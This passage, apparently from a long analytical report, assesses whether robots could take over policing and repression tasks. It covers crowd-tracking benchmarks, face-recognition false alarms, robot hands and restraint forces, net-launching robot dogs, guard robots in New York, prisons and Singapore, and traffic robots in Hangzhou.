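Ye and colleagues then ran 17 existing methods on the recordings. The best one combined a tracker with software that learned during the walk to tell the target from everyone else. Its F-score, which combines how often the software finds the target with how often its choice is right, was 66 out of 100. The same method scored 99 on an older set of robot recordings in which the target disappeared only four times. High scores in quiet corridors are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work in a crowded market.

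A stricter measure is more relevant to arrests. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the target's visible time a method could cover if it was cautious enough never to follow the wrong person. The best result was 16%. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a badly placed box as an error even if the box is on the right person. But a robot that must never pick the wrong person would still spend most of the walk unsure where its target was.

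The targets in this test also wanted to be followed. None of these three tests was designed to measure tracking in a panicking or hostile crowd. JRDB shows campus life, where people walk at a normal pace and nobody tries to block the camera. Running, smoke and people deliberately crowding around the target would presumably lower the scores, but these results do not show by how much.

### Getting through the crowd

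People steered the cart in *TPT-Bench* and the robot in JRDB, so these recordings test only how well software tracks people. A robot following someone must also keep up, and a cautious robot can come to a halt in a dense crowd, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

The problem comes from the way many robots plan. The planner predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and refuses any path that might hit one. The further ahead it looks, the less certain it is, so the area it avoids around each person grows. If people stand at random with a density of *d* per square metre, and the robot's centre must stay at least *r* metres from each of them, then the share of the ground that remains open is about

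open share = e^(−π*dr*²)

In a crowd of 0.5 people per square metre, a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from each person has 68% of the ground open to it. If uncertainty about where people will move in the next two seconds adds another metre to that distance, only 3% is left. The planner then finds no safe route and the robot stops, even though a person would walk through easily.

People get through dense crowds because they expect others to make room. The main remedy is to give the robot the same expectation by having it predict how pedestrians will react to its movement. Peter Trautman's team at Caltech tested this in a busy university canteen and published the results of 488 runs in 2015. At densities of up to about 0.8 people per square metre, the robot did roughly as well as a human teleoperator. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often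 as one that did. Other teams have since trained navigation policies in simulation, as is done for walking, but these may fail if real pedestrians behave differently from the simulated ones.

All of these methods rely on people stepping aside, as diners with trays do because they also want to avoid a collision. Protesters who link arms won't move, so the robot would have to wait, go around them, or push and risk falling over. The robot would be at a serious disadvantage in a pursuit through an unfriendly crowd, even if it never lost sight of its target.

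### A hundred false alarms a day

Face recognition has a different problem, which comes from the number of innocent people who walk past. Suppose a station has 100,000 passers-by a day, and the system wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of them to someone on a watchlist. It then produces

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day.

If ten wanted people also pass and the system recognises nine of them, the police receive 109 alarms. Only 8% of these are right, even though the system is 99.9% accurate on innocent people. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms takes an officer about nine hours.

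The length of the watchlist matters too. If each comparison with a single photograph has a false match rate *f*, and the list has *N* people on it, then the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent passer-by is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when the result is small.

With *f* at one in a million, a list of 1,000 people gives the rate of 1 in 1,000 used above. A government that extended the list to 10,000 names would face about 1,000 false alarms a day at the same station. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not quite, since some faces resemble many others.)

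The operator can require a closer match before the system raises an alarm. This reduces false alarms, but the system also misses more wanted people, especially in poor light or from the side. A second photograph from a better angle also helps, although an innocent person who looks very like the suspect may be wrongly matched in both checks.

If a robot only watches and reports, a hundred false alarms a day are only a nuisance, because an officer can compare the two pictures and dismiss most of them. A robot that seized people without that check would grab a hundred innocent passengers a day at one station. Even a regime that tolerated this would need staff to work out who the robot had caught.

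### Hidden faces and borrowed eyes

People who don't want to be recognised can cover their faces, and masks, hats and umbrellas are common in crowds anyway. Some software recognises a person's gait or clothing instead, but people can easily take off a coat. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) shows that deliberately altered images can also sharply lower the scores of pedestrian trackers, though altering a robot's video is much harder than covering a face. If a government bans masks, a robot only has to detect that a face is covered, which is far easier than identifying the person.

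Police can track the person with cameras on buildings and drones overhead, and send the target's position to a robot on the ground. Trackers score much higher with a view from above, and the robot would then need its own cameras mainly for the last few metres. In a city that already has thousands of cameras, this seems more likely than a robot that searches for someone by itself.

This arrangement does not remove the problem entirely. The rate of roughly one identity switch every 18 seconds on MOT20 was measured with cameras in this kind of position. The system also has to re-identify the target whenever they walk out of one camera's view and into another's. MOT20 doesn't test this, since it counts a person who leaves the picture and comes back as someone new. The arrangement also needs a working network, which an occupying army may not have in a hostile town.

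Police can also remove the need to follow anyone by sending people through a turnstile or checkpoint, where they pass one at a time, close to the camera and facing it. Few faces are hidden, and although false alarms still occur, an officer can deal with each one before the person leaves.

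## Hands and physical force: everyday-task trials, a car factory and the restraint of people

Officers at a checkpoint also open bags, unlock barriers and take people by the arm. A robot needs hands to do this, and Timothy B. Lee doubted robots mainly because of their hands.

### How a robot learns a manual task

Many of the most capable robot hands now run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. Google DeepMind introduced these models in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. If someone says "I'm thirsty", the model can direct the robot to find a drink and pick it up. Programmers previously had to write such sequences themselves.

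Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures on the web, so it can recognise a key and has some idea what keys are for. They then train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, from which it learns to grip, push and lift. Finally, they fine-tune it for a particular job. A person teleoperates the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, and the network learns to reproduce the movements. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network to minimise

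error = average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

over every moment in the recordings.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the American startup Physical Intelligence measured how much the robot recordings contribute. After fine-tuning, a model that had learned from the recordings succeeded in 52% of attempts at a set of household tasks. A standard vision-language model without this robot training never succeeded and got only 9% of the way through a task on average, so knowing what an object is for evidently doesn't help much with handling it.

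A search robot can learn the basic skills it needs from recordings made in kitchens and warehouses, so a police force would have to supply only the demonstrations for its own tasks.

### What the recordings leave out

The demonstrations show where the robot's hand went, but mostly not how hard it pressed. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta that much of the information a robot needs to control force intelligently is missing from videos and human demonstrations. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that the models basically learn to move from one pose to the next. An ordinary egg and a steel egg can look the same, but the ordinary egg will break if the robot squeezes it hard.

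Engineers have known how to control force for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × speed

If a robot is writing on a whiteboard, its programmer makes the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface, so the pen presses gently and still draws accurate lines. But the programmer has to know a lot about the robot, the board and the task beforehand.

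A robot hand that has learned to close to a fixed width will grip suspects' wrists with different force depending on their size. Suppose the hand has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and has learned to close to 5 cm. It would exert almost no force on a wrist 5 cm wide, but would squeeze a 7 cm wrist with 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg sack. The same movement could therefore let one person slip away and hurt another.

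Many robots get around the problem by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, a robotics researcher at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely if the car moves very slowly. Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves very slowly when it grasps car parts, partly for this reason. But a robot can't rely on moving slowly when it has to restrain someone who is trying to escape.

Roboticists disagree about how much a robot can do without a sense of force. Benjie Holson, who designed the household tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted, had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require one. But the company's robots did both by sight alone, he explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. More demonstrations had made up for the missing sense. Parada thinks that even an internet-sized collection of position data would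 very likely not be enough by itself. Sight probably works best when the robot can see its grip and has time to correct it. It would help much less when the robot's hand is inside a full bag or behind a suspect's back.

### Fifteen household tasks

Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025, after a robot sports event in Beijing disappointed him. He wanted to see robots do chores instead of boxing. His 15 tasks fall into five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. An eight-year-old could do most of them.

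Physical Intelligence needed only three and a half months to demonstrate ten of the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Its robots opened a self-closing door and held it open while going through, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. To use a key, a robot had to pick it up from a table, turn it round in its grippers without putting it down, insert it and twist.

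These were real achievements, but the robots were slow and unreliable. They took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. Their success rate averaged 52%, and their progress through a task averaged 72%. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed runs got (72 − 52) ÷ 48 = 42% of the way on average, so a robot that fails may stop with a key stuck in a lock.

Most tasks needed less than nine hours of demonstrations, and the sock task took 176 successful examples. The robots were physically unable to do two of the gold tasks. Their gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robots could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which Physical Intelligence did not count as a success.

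A robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era soon beat these results. In April 2026, it peeled an orange without a tool 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with one, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It was also 25% faster at the lock task and needed about a third fewer examples to learn the sock task.

Holson had published a harder list of tasks in January, including hammering a nail, making a bed and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. The tasks Holson calls "long horizon" each take a person five minutes or less.

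### A car factory and the warehouses

Robots do much better when the job stays the same. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Without a teleoperator, they picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

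Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance markedly, and that performance dropped little on the real line. The Chinese journalist 宋 (2026) reports this in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* and adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded 24 times out of 25, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. If they succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, it would almost certainly be between 94% and 98%.

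Google also tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier models. These gains are also hard to interpret without the earlier models' success rates, because a 100% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

Simpler machines have a much longer record. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, unloads boxes from lorries and containers. The robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. Even at 99.9%, the fleet would need help with about 800 boxes a week, though in a warehouse someone can pick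 up the box by hand.

| Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's household tasks | 52% on average | 4 to 10 times slower than a person |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | About 5 times slower |
| Sorting parcels for an hour (Figure) | Over 95% | About 4 times slower |
| Sorting car brackets (Apptronik and Google DeepMind) | 96% | Not disclosed |
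| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Unloading boxes and similar warehouse work | Over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | Stretch appears faster than people |

The highest scores come from repetitive work with similar objects. Rivière and Denain reached the same conclusion in February 2026, after reviewing 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks for the research institute Epoch AI. Companies already sell robots that find their way around streets, warehouses and the seabed, but most robots that handle objects are still in the laboratory, apart from those doing simple tasks in controlled places. An error of 10 cm is harmless when a robot crosses a room but makes it miss a glass it is reaching for.

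### Objects and tasks the robot has never seen

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck, ahead of speed. Most demonstrations show robots trained for one task in one setting, and success there is weak evidence of success elsewhere. They noticed, for example, that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned particular locks rather than how locks work.

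In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI's reporter visited in May 2026, the company Galbot had to train its robot on every new product. That was manageable because it took only five minutes per product, but police can't train a robot in advance on the contents of a stranger's pockets.

There has been progress on transfer since Epoch's review. On 20 August 2026, the startup Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon announced that its model S1 can learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. If this works widely, an officer could show a robot once how a particular lock opens instead of spending a working day on demonstrations. The robot would still need someone to show it the task, and might do it unreliably.

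Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, considers the problem of changing backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company. Other changes remain difficult. He gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether current robots could cope with this. A guard who searches bags encounters such differences all day.

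General-purpose language models might help with unfamiliar situations because they know so much about the world, but combining them with vision-language-action models does not yet preserve the full strengths of both. Tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models handle objects far better when they supervise a vision-language-action model than when they control the robot directly. Supervision slightly worsened results on tasks the vision-language-action model could already do, but the strongest language models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

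### Bags, locks and handcuffs

Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* points out that a person can find a shirt in a packed gym bag by touch, without taking everything out. A robot that relies on sight would have to empty the bag item by item. Galbot's warehouse robot took about 40 seconds per item, and the company claims that newer installations are twice as fast. At those speeds, emptying a 30-item bag would take 10 to 20 minutes, and the robot would also have to handle clothes, cables and wallets it had never seen.

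Security staff can avoid most of this work by putting bags through an X-ray machine. A robot could lift the bags onto the belt, which is close to what warehouse robots already do, and officers would then open only the suspicious ones. This saves labour at a fixed checkpoint but is less useful for searching a flat, where someone may have hidden a pistol behind a drawer or inside a mattress.

Locked doors are also easier for guard robots than for police robots. A guard robot that works in one building can learn its locks, or the owner can fit electronic locks that open by radio and need no hands. In a raid, police usually have no key, so the robot would have to pick the lock or break the door. A person with a battering ram is faster, and a heavy ground robot that drives through the door may be too, but neither is suitable if the police want to enter quietly.

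Handcuffing looks easier at first, because the cuffs are always the same and wrists vary less than bags. If the person cooperates, the robot has to hold one wrist, push the cuff shut around it, check that it isn't too tight, and repeat this with the other wrist. If this takes eight steps and each one succeeds 96% of the time, as in the Mercedes trial, the robot would finish without a second attempt in 0.96⁸ = 72% of cases. It could retry most of these steps while the person stood still. A five-fingered hand may also be dexterous enough. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's robots could already tie knots and seal plastic bags with one in July 2026.

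A police force could therefore probably train a robot to handcuff people who hold out their hands, but the police need more help with people who resist.

### Why a resisting person is harder than any object

Unlike a bracket in a bin, someone resisting arrest may pull away when a robot touches them, twist, drop to the ground or grab the robot's arm, and may change tactics when one fails. The robot has to respond within a fraction of a second to movements that depend partly on its own.

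Training data for this would also be hard to collect. Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as largely a shortage of data, meaning that robots can learn a physical skill if developers can record enough examples of it. To record arrests, a teleoperated robot would have to grapple hundreds of times with people who were really resisting. Volunteers in padded suits could provide some of this data, but they would probably hold back, and the robot could injure them. Police body cameras record many real arrests, but not the forces involved. A regime indifferent to injuries could gather examples much more easily, for instance by using prisoners.

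The robot also has to stay within a narrow range of force. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, recommends limits for the force on a trapped body part. They are 160 newtons for the forearm or wrist and 140 newtons for the chest, roughly the weights of 16 kg and 14 kg. Suppose two rubber-covered fingers press on a forearm from opposite sides with 160 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The grip then withstands a pull of

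2 × 0.5 × 160 = 160 newtons.

An adult who braces both feet can pull harder than that and get free. The robot would hold better if its fingers closed all the way round the wrist, as a handcuff does, but it first has to get them around it.

The force limits apply to workplaces, and police officers regularly use more force. Exceeding the limits doesn't necessarily cause injury, but the robot has to estimate how much more force is safe for the particular person and keep updating that estimate. Someone who can't breathe under a robot's weight may struggle harder, and a robot that responded to every movement with more pressure would restrict their breathing further. A trained officer can ask whether the person is all right, listen to their breathing and reduce the pressure.

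Balance adds another difficulty. If a robot stands upright and rigid, a horizontal pull starts to tip it over when

pull × height of the pull > weight × distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet, measured along the ground.

If a humanoid weighs 80 kg and its feet extend 12 cm from the centre to the edge, someone pulling it at a height of 1.2 metres would begin to tip it with a force of 80 × 9.8 × 0.12 ÷ 1.2 = 78 newtons, about the weight of an 8 kg bag. The robot can resist a stronger pull by leaning back or stepping, but it would need to do so while holding the suspect, who could suddenly let go to make it fall. Police officers have the same weakness and deal with it by working in pairs or taking the person to the ground. A robot on a heavy wheeled base would be harder to topple.

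Strength is also a limit. The Chinese state aerospace company AVIC has built a 1.8-metre, 80 kg humanoid for loading missiles onto aircraft. It can handle loads of up to 15 kg, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026). Even three of these robots together could not lift an average adult who had gone limp, as peaceful protesters have long done.

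Developers are teaching robots to avoid contact with people. According to *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind designs its models to stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but does not guarantee this as a safety-rated system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, but a robot would have to come closer than that to arrest someone.

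Teleoperation could supply the missing judgment, because a human operator could recognise a person in distress and talk to them. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argues that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it. But without equipment that transmits touch, the operator wouldn't feel the person struggling either, and any delay on the radio link would make the robot's grip harder to control.

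### A net instead of hands

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, the Chinese company NEXWISE showed a robot dog fitted with a net launcher, so that it can catch a person without grappling. The robot locks onto a chosen target and fires a net from 5 to 10 metres away. The launcher is electromagnetic, which makes it quieter than a gunpowder one. One version can fire two nets in succession. The company suggests using the robot at schools, hospitals, banks and government buildings, and to help police catch suspects.

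A net removes much of the difficulty of restraining someone. The robot needs no fingers, a suspect 5 metres away can't pull it over, and the net adapts to the shape of the body without the robot having to control its force. Netting the wrong person is also easier to undo than shooting them, because officers can untangle them. A net can still cause injury, since someone who is running when it wraps around their legs may fall hard onto the pavement.

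The range leaves little time to aim, because a person sprinting past at 6 metres per second covers 5 metres in less than a second. In a crowd, the net could easily catch a bystander, and the robot might already be following the wrong person. Global Times reports a trade-fair demonstration and the company's own description of the system, both weak evidence of how well it would work in a street.

In NEXWISE's plan, the robot dog identifies the suspect, a person controls the net launcher remotely, and security staff on the spot deal with whoever is caught. This could make arrests safer for officers and reduce the number needed to catch someone who runs. A government would still depend on officers' cooperation, because those who sympathised with a netted protester could cut the net open.

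## Guard robots in a New York subway station, in US police forces and in prisons

Most guard robots in service have no hands or net launcher. Knightscope, the Silicon Valley company that has won the most US contracts for them, says its robots "deter, detect and report". In the autumn of 2023, its K5 robot patrolled the Times Square subway station in New York.

### The K5 at Times Square

In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced a seven-month trial of the robot and compared it to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Fortune (2023) reported. Patrols began in late September, according to JOLT Digest's *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*.

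The K5 is an egg-shaped machine on wheels that weighs about 190 kg. It has four cameras that record video but no sound, moves at up to 3 miles per hour and can't climb stairs, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. A thief could therefore escape it by jogging away or taking the stairs. On the day the police announced the robot, they also announced a GPS tag for pursuits, which they can launch at a stolen car.

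Adams called the robot a good investment because it cost only $9 an hour, but two police officers had to accompany it at all times, Police1 reported. He suggested that the officers were there to prevent vandalism and promised that the robot would work without them after the trial. A robot with two escorts needs 8.4 people to cover a post around the clock, compared with the usual 4.2. Because the officers were always present, the trial did not test whether the K5 could replace one.

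The price per hour of actual patrol was probably higher too. The police spent $12,250 on the lease, according to Fox News' *‘Kind of scary:’ Not all subway riders on board with NYC’s robot*, and a city spokesperson said the robot had been in storage since early December. If it patrolled for eight hours on each of about 70 nights, the lease cost $22 per hour, not counting the officers' pay.

It is unclear why the city did not keep the robot. The police said only that the K5 had "completed its pilot deployment", and city leaders did not answer when the non-profit outlet Proof News asked why they had not renewed it. The escorts, the stairs and the public criticism are plausible reasons.

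### What happened in other places

Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, and at least 13 of them had ended by August 2026, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. The count relies partly on news articles, which probably cover embarrassing failures more often than robots that patrol without incident.

Some of the robots struggled with basic tasks. San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and found that it had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and that it did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. The airport turned down a one-year lease, though it would have cost only $21,000.

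The police in Dublin, Ohio, gave up their K5 in May 2026, less than ten months into a two-year trial. The city had spent over $67,000, and the robot had led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases (Knutsson, 2026, *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests*). The lack of arrests does not by itself show that the robot failed, because a robot that scared off every criminal would also have led to none. But the city said that the robot had not fully met its operational needs.

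The deterrent effect of guard robots is hard to measure. In early 2026, the city of Salem, Oregon, used three robots from another company, Daxbot, to keep trespassers out of a parking garage. A police sergeant said complaints about the garage had been "drastically down" since the three-month trial ended, but could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

Deterrence may also wear off as people learn that nothing happens if they ignore the robot. A Daxbot in Tempe, Arizona, ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave the premises, and Pioth's video of himself outwitting it reached a national television show. He kept visiting, and he said the robots eventually stopped shouting at him and instead paused, looked at him and drove on slowly.

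Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Dublin was spending roughly $80,000 a year on its robot. Private guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, and a round-the-clock post takes 4.2 full-time guards, so it costs about $168,000 a year in wages. A robot at Dublin's price would save about half of that if it could hold the post alone, but nothing if a guard still had to stand nearby.

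The K5 has also had accidents. In 2016, one rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley. Knightscope apologised but said the robot had swerved to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. A year later, another K5 fell into a fountain in Washington. These are only the incidents that made the news, so they cannot be used to estimate an accident rate.

Public opposition can end a deployment even when the robot works. An animal shelter in San Francisco dropped its K5 after an outcry (Morris, 2017, *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*). A police state could ignore such protests, but it would still have to fix the problems San Antonio found.

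### Knightscope's turn to human guards

Knightscope's robot fleet is probably small. *Force For Good* (Li, 2026), a letter to shareholders from the company's chief executive, reports more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents in Network", but this is not a count of robots, since the company also sells emergency phones and employs human guards.

Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports $1.9 million in service revenue for the third quarter of 2025, or about $7.6 million a year. The San Antonio lease would have cost $21,000 a year, while a robot leased around the clock at $9 an hour would cost about $79,000. If all the service revenue had come from robots at prices in this range, the company would have had roughly 100 to 360 on lease. The true number is probably lower, since some of the revenue came from other products. In the filing, Knightscope warns investors of a "limited number of deployments".

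Since then, revenue has grown very quickly, mostly because Knightscope bought Event Risk, a security company with human guards, in early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Knightscope had revenue of $8.7 million and a net loss of $11.8 million, and ended it with $6.8 million in cash. On 2 December, Knightscope (2026) announced that it would cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year.

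Knightscope has begun manufacturing the K7, a four-wheeled outdoor robot, and planned the first deployments for the last quarter of the year (Knightscope, 2026). For now, it sells robots and guards together. Li told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, "but the combination can be very powerful."

### The robots that US police send in first

American police departments get more use out of remotely controlled robots, which they send into places where an officer might be shot or blown up. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes how these robots handle bombs, carry cameras into dangerous rooms and let negotiators talk to people who have barricaded themselves in. If a robot gets stuck on a staircase, the police lose some time and perhaps the robot.

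This work suits robots well. The jobs are rare and short, so battery life matters little, and they are dangerous enough to justify having several officers support one robot. The same features make the work a poor guide to routine policing, because the robot protects officers without reducing the number a department needs.

In July 2016, Dallas police used such a robot to kill a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine other people. During a standoff, they used the robot to set off an explosive beside him. It was the first time US police had killed a suspect with a robot. The robot needed no aim, dexterity or judgment, because the man was cornered and officers had decided to kill him. An explosive is useless for making an arrest, though, and far too dangerous to use near bystanders.

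San Francisco tried to write rules for such cases in 2022. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval to use it, so the city had to state what its robots were for. On 29 November, the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. The following week, after protests, they reversed the decision.

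In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The promise has no legal force, and a buyer can bolt a weapon to a robot without the maker's help.

Lack of interest may have restrained American police as much as any rule. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had developed mines for ending standoffs and rushed to add face recognition to body cameras, but police departments did not want them. This could change after a few more attacks like the one in Dallas.

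Unarmed robots have meanwhile become more common. New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, then announced in 2023 that they would bring it back and introduce the K5. In 2026, Boston Dynamics' robot dogs patrolled two World Cup stadiums. The US government has banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, citing their surveillance capabilities. This presumably keeps American police from buying cheap Chinese models such as the Unitree G1, which makes a large fleet more expensive.

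### Robots in prisons

A prison is in some ways an easier place for a guard robot than a subway station. The floors are flat, the layout stays the same and the staff control every door. Much of the work is also watching corridors where nothing happens.

South Korea tried robot guards in 2012 at a prison in Pohang. The robots were meant to patrol the corridors at night, look for signs of violence or attempted suicide and alert the guards, who could then speak to prisoners through the robots. Their designers did not intend them to restrain anyone. The trial does not seem to have led to regular use.

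After a sharp rise in violence by inmates, Singapore's prison service planned a three-month trial of a robot called PROTECT in three institutions from October 2026, according to GDN Online. The robot patrols autonomously, recognises people and sends live video and sound to a command centre. If a fight breaks out, officers can remotely set off its pepper spray, a loud acoustic device or distracting lights.

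PROTECT weighs 510 kg, which should make it very hard to push over. Suppose its wheels are 35 cm from its centre. By the same formula that gave 78 newtons for an 80 kg humanoid, someone pulling at a height of 1.2 metres would need

510 × 9.8 × 0.35 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1,460 newtons

to start tipping it, roughly the weight of 150 kg. A few prisoners together might manage it, or they could simply throw a blanket over the cameras.

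The pepper spray also helps make up for the robot's lack of hands, because it can stop a fight without the robot touching anyone. But in a closed corridor it will also hit the person under attack. Officers then have to separate the prisoners, handcuff them and treat their eyes.

Even so, a robot that can only watch and call for help could greatly reduce the number of guards. Suppose a prison has one guard in each of 20 corridors at all times. It needs 20 × 4.2 = 84 guards. If robots watched the corridors and a team of four guards stood ready to respond, it would need 4 × 4.2 = 17. (This leaves out meals, cell searches and escorts, which also take people.)

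The plan works as long as prisoners cause trouble in one corridor at a time. In a riot across all 20 corridors, the robots would record everything and use up their pepper spray, and four guards would be left to do the work of 20. The prison would need to bring in police or soldiers from outside. A government with many such prisons could still manage with far fewer guards on ordinary days, and would have to worry about the loyalty of fewer people.

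Robots can also take over prison work other than guarding. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) is developing driverless trucks and mobile robots to carry food and goods around prison compounds.

### Singapore's plan for humanoids

HTX develops technology for Singapore's "Home Team", which includes the police, prisons, immigration, civil defence and narcotics agencies. In May 2025, the government promised S$100 million to a new centre for humanoid robots. In a speech, *Launch of AI TechXplore*, the minister Teo said the aim was to move from pre-programmed machines to ones that can "move, think, and act autonomously".

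The plan begins with teleoperation. An operator wears a virtual-reality headset and an exo-suit that transfers body movements to the robot, according to BritCham Singapore. HTX expected these robots to be ready by mid-2027 for firefighting, hazardous-materials work and search and rescue. Autonomous robots were to follow in 2029. HTX called them fully autonomous, but Stomp reported that people would still supervise them.

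The programme is running slightly late and has become more ambitious. The minister promised in the speech that the centre would open in the second quarter of 2026, but by April the date had moved to September (Dai Bieu Nhan Dan, 2026). In October, CNN Indonesia's *Singapura bakal punya polisi robot humanoid AI 2028 nanti* (2026) gave 2028 as the target for humanoids that would help with dangerous police work and with tasks in prisons.

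HTX is working with the chip company Nvidia and the French company Mistral on AI for public safety, and has an agreement with the Singaporean technology firm NCS that covers robotics, according to SecurityBrief Asia. CNN Indonesia also links the defence company ST Engineering and a firm called General Robotics to the humanoid programme.

The robots HTX has shown so far do much easier work. Its humanoid CORA was at a trade fair in 2026 to play "Simon Says" with visitors, and HTX suggests using it at community events. GIBSON, a wheeled patrol robot, is closer to real police work. HTX began testing it with airport police in July 2025 to help officers cover long distances on patrol.

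If autonomy is not ready until 2029, humanoids in 2028 will need operators. Teleoperation makes sense for a chemical spill, where one trained person can work from a safe distance. It would not save staff in a prison corridor, because every humanoid on duty would need its own operator.

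## Traffic and patrol robots on Chinese streets: the Hangzhou deployment

Chinese police already use humanoid robots on ordinary streets, mostly to direct traffic. The best-documented example is in Hangzhou, a large city in eastern China. Since 1 May 2026, its traffic police have stationed 15 robots at busy junctions around the West Lake and the main shopping streets. The robots are T2 models from the local company Supcon Information. *Hangzhou AI Traffic Robot Hits the Streets* (Chen, 2025) reports that the project began in October 2025, when police started testing a single robot at junctions.

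The T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kg, rolls on four wheels and wears a police cap. Its arms have seven joints each and can make a traffic officer's hand signals.

### From a crossed stop line to a police file

When a man on an electric bike stops past the line at a red light, the robot's cameras and radar detect him and its onboard software classifies this as a violation. The robot then speaks to him, identifying him by his clothes. In People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a T2 asks "the gentleman in black" to reverse behind the line, and the rider does so immediately. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot saves a record of the violation and sends it to a warning centre run by the traffic police. A person there decides what happens next, according to The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

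The software has to track the same person to count three reminders. This is far easier than following someone through a crowd, because the rider is waiting at a red light a few metres away. Someone who rides past without a helmet may be gone before the second reminder, so most of the files are probably about people who stay where they are.

The robot makes one of eight standard arm signals in time with the traffic lights. The signals duplicate the lights, so drivers can still follow the lights if a robot stops working. This makes traffic duty a first job in which failures matter less.

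The robots work from 7 am to 6 pm and move between preset positions without remote control, Supcon's Cao Hui told Reuters (*Guess who's policing the streets?*, The Star, August 2026). Police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. At first, each robot could watch only one direction. A September upgrade let the robots turn to face different parts of a junction, plan their own routes, stop for obstacles and obey traffic lights when crossing, according to *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了* (骆 and 李, 2026).

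The German think tank Merics said in April that Chinese humanoids were still mostly pre-programmed or teleoperated, as The Star's *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?* (2026) reports. The T2 has more autonomy than most of them because it detects a violation, chooses whom to warn and speaks by itself. But people have fixed the list of violations, the hand signals and the response in advance.

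### No power to fine, stop or arrest

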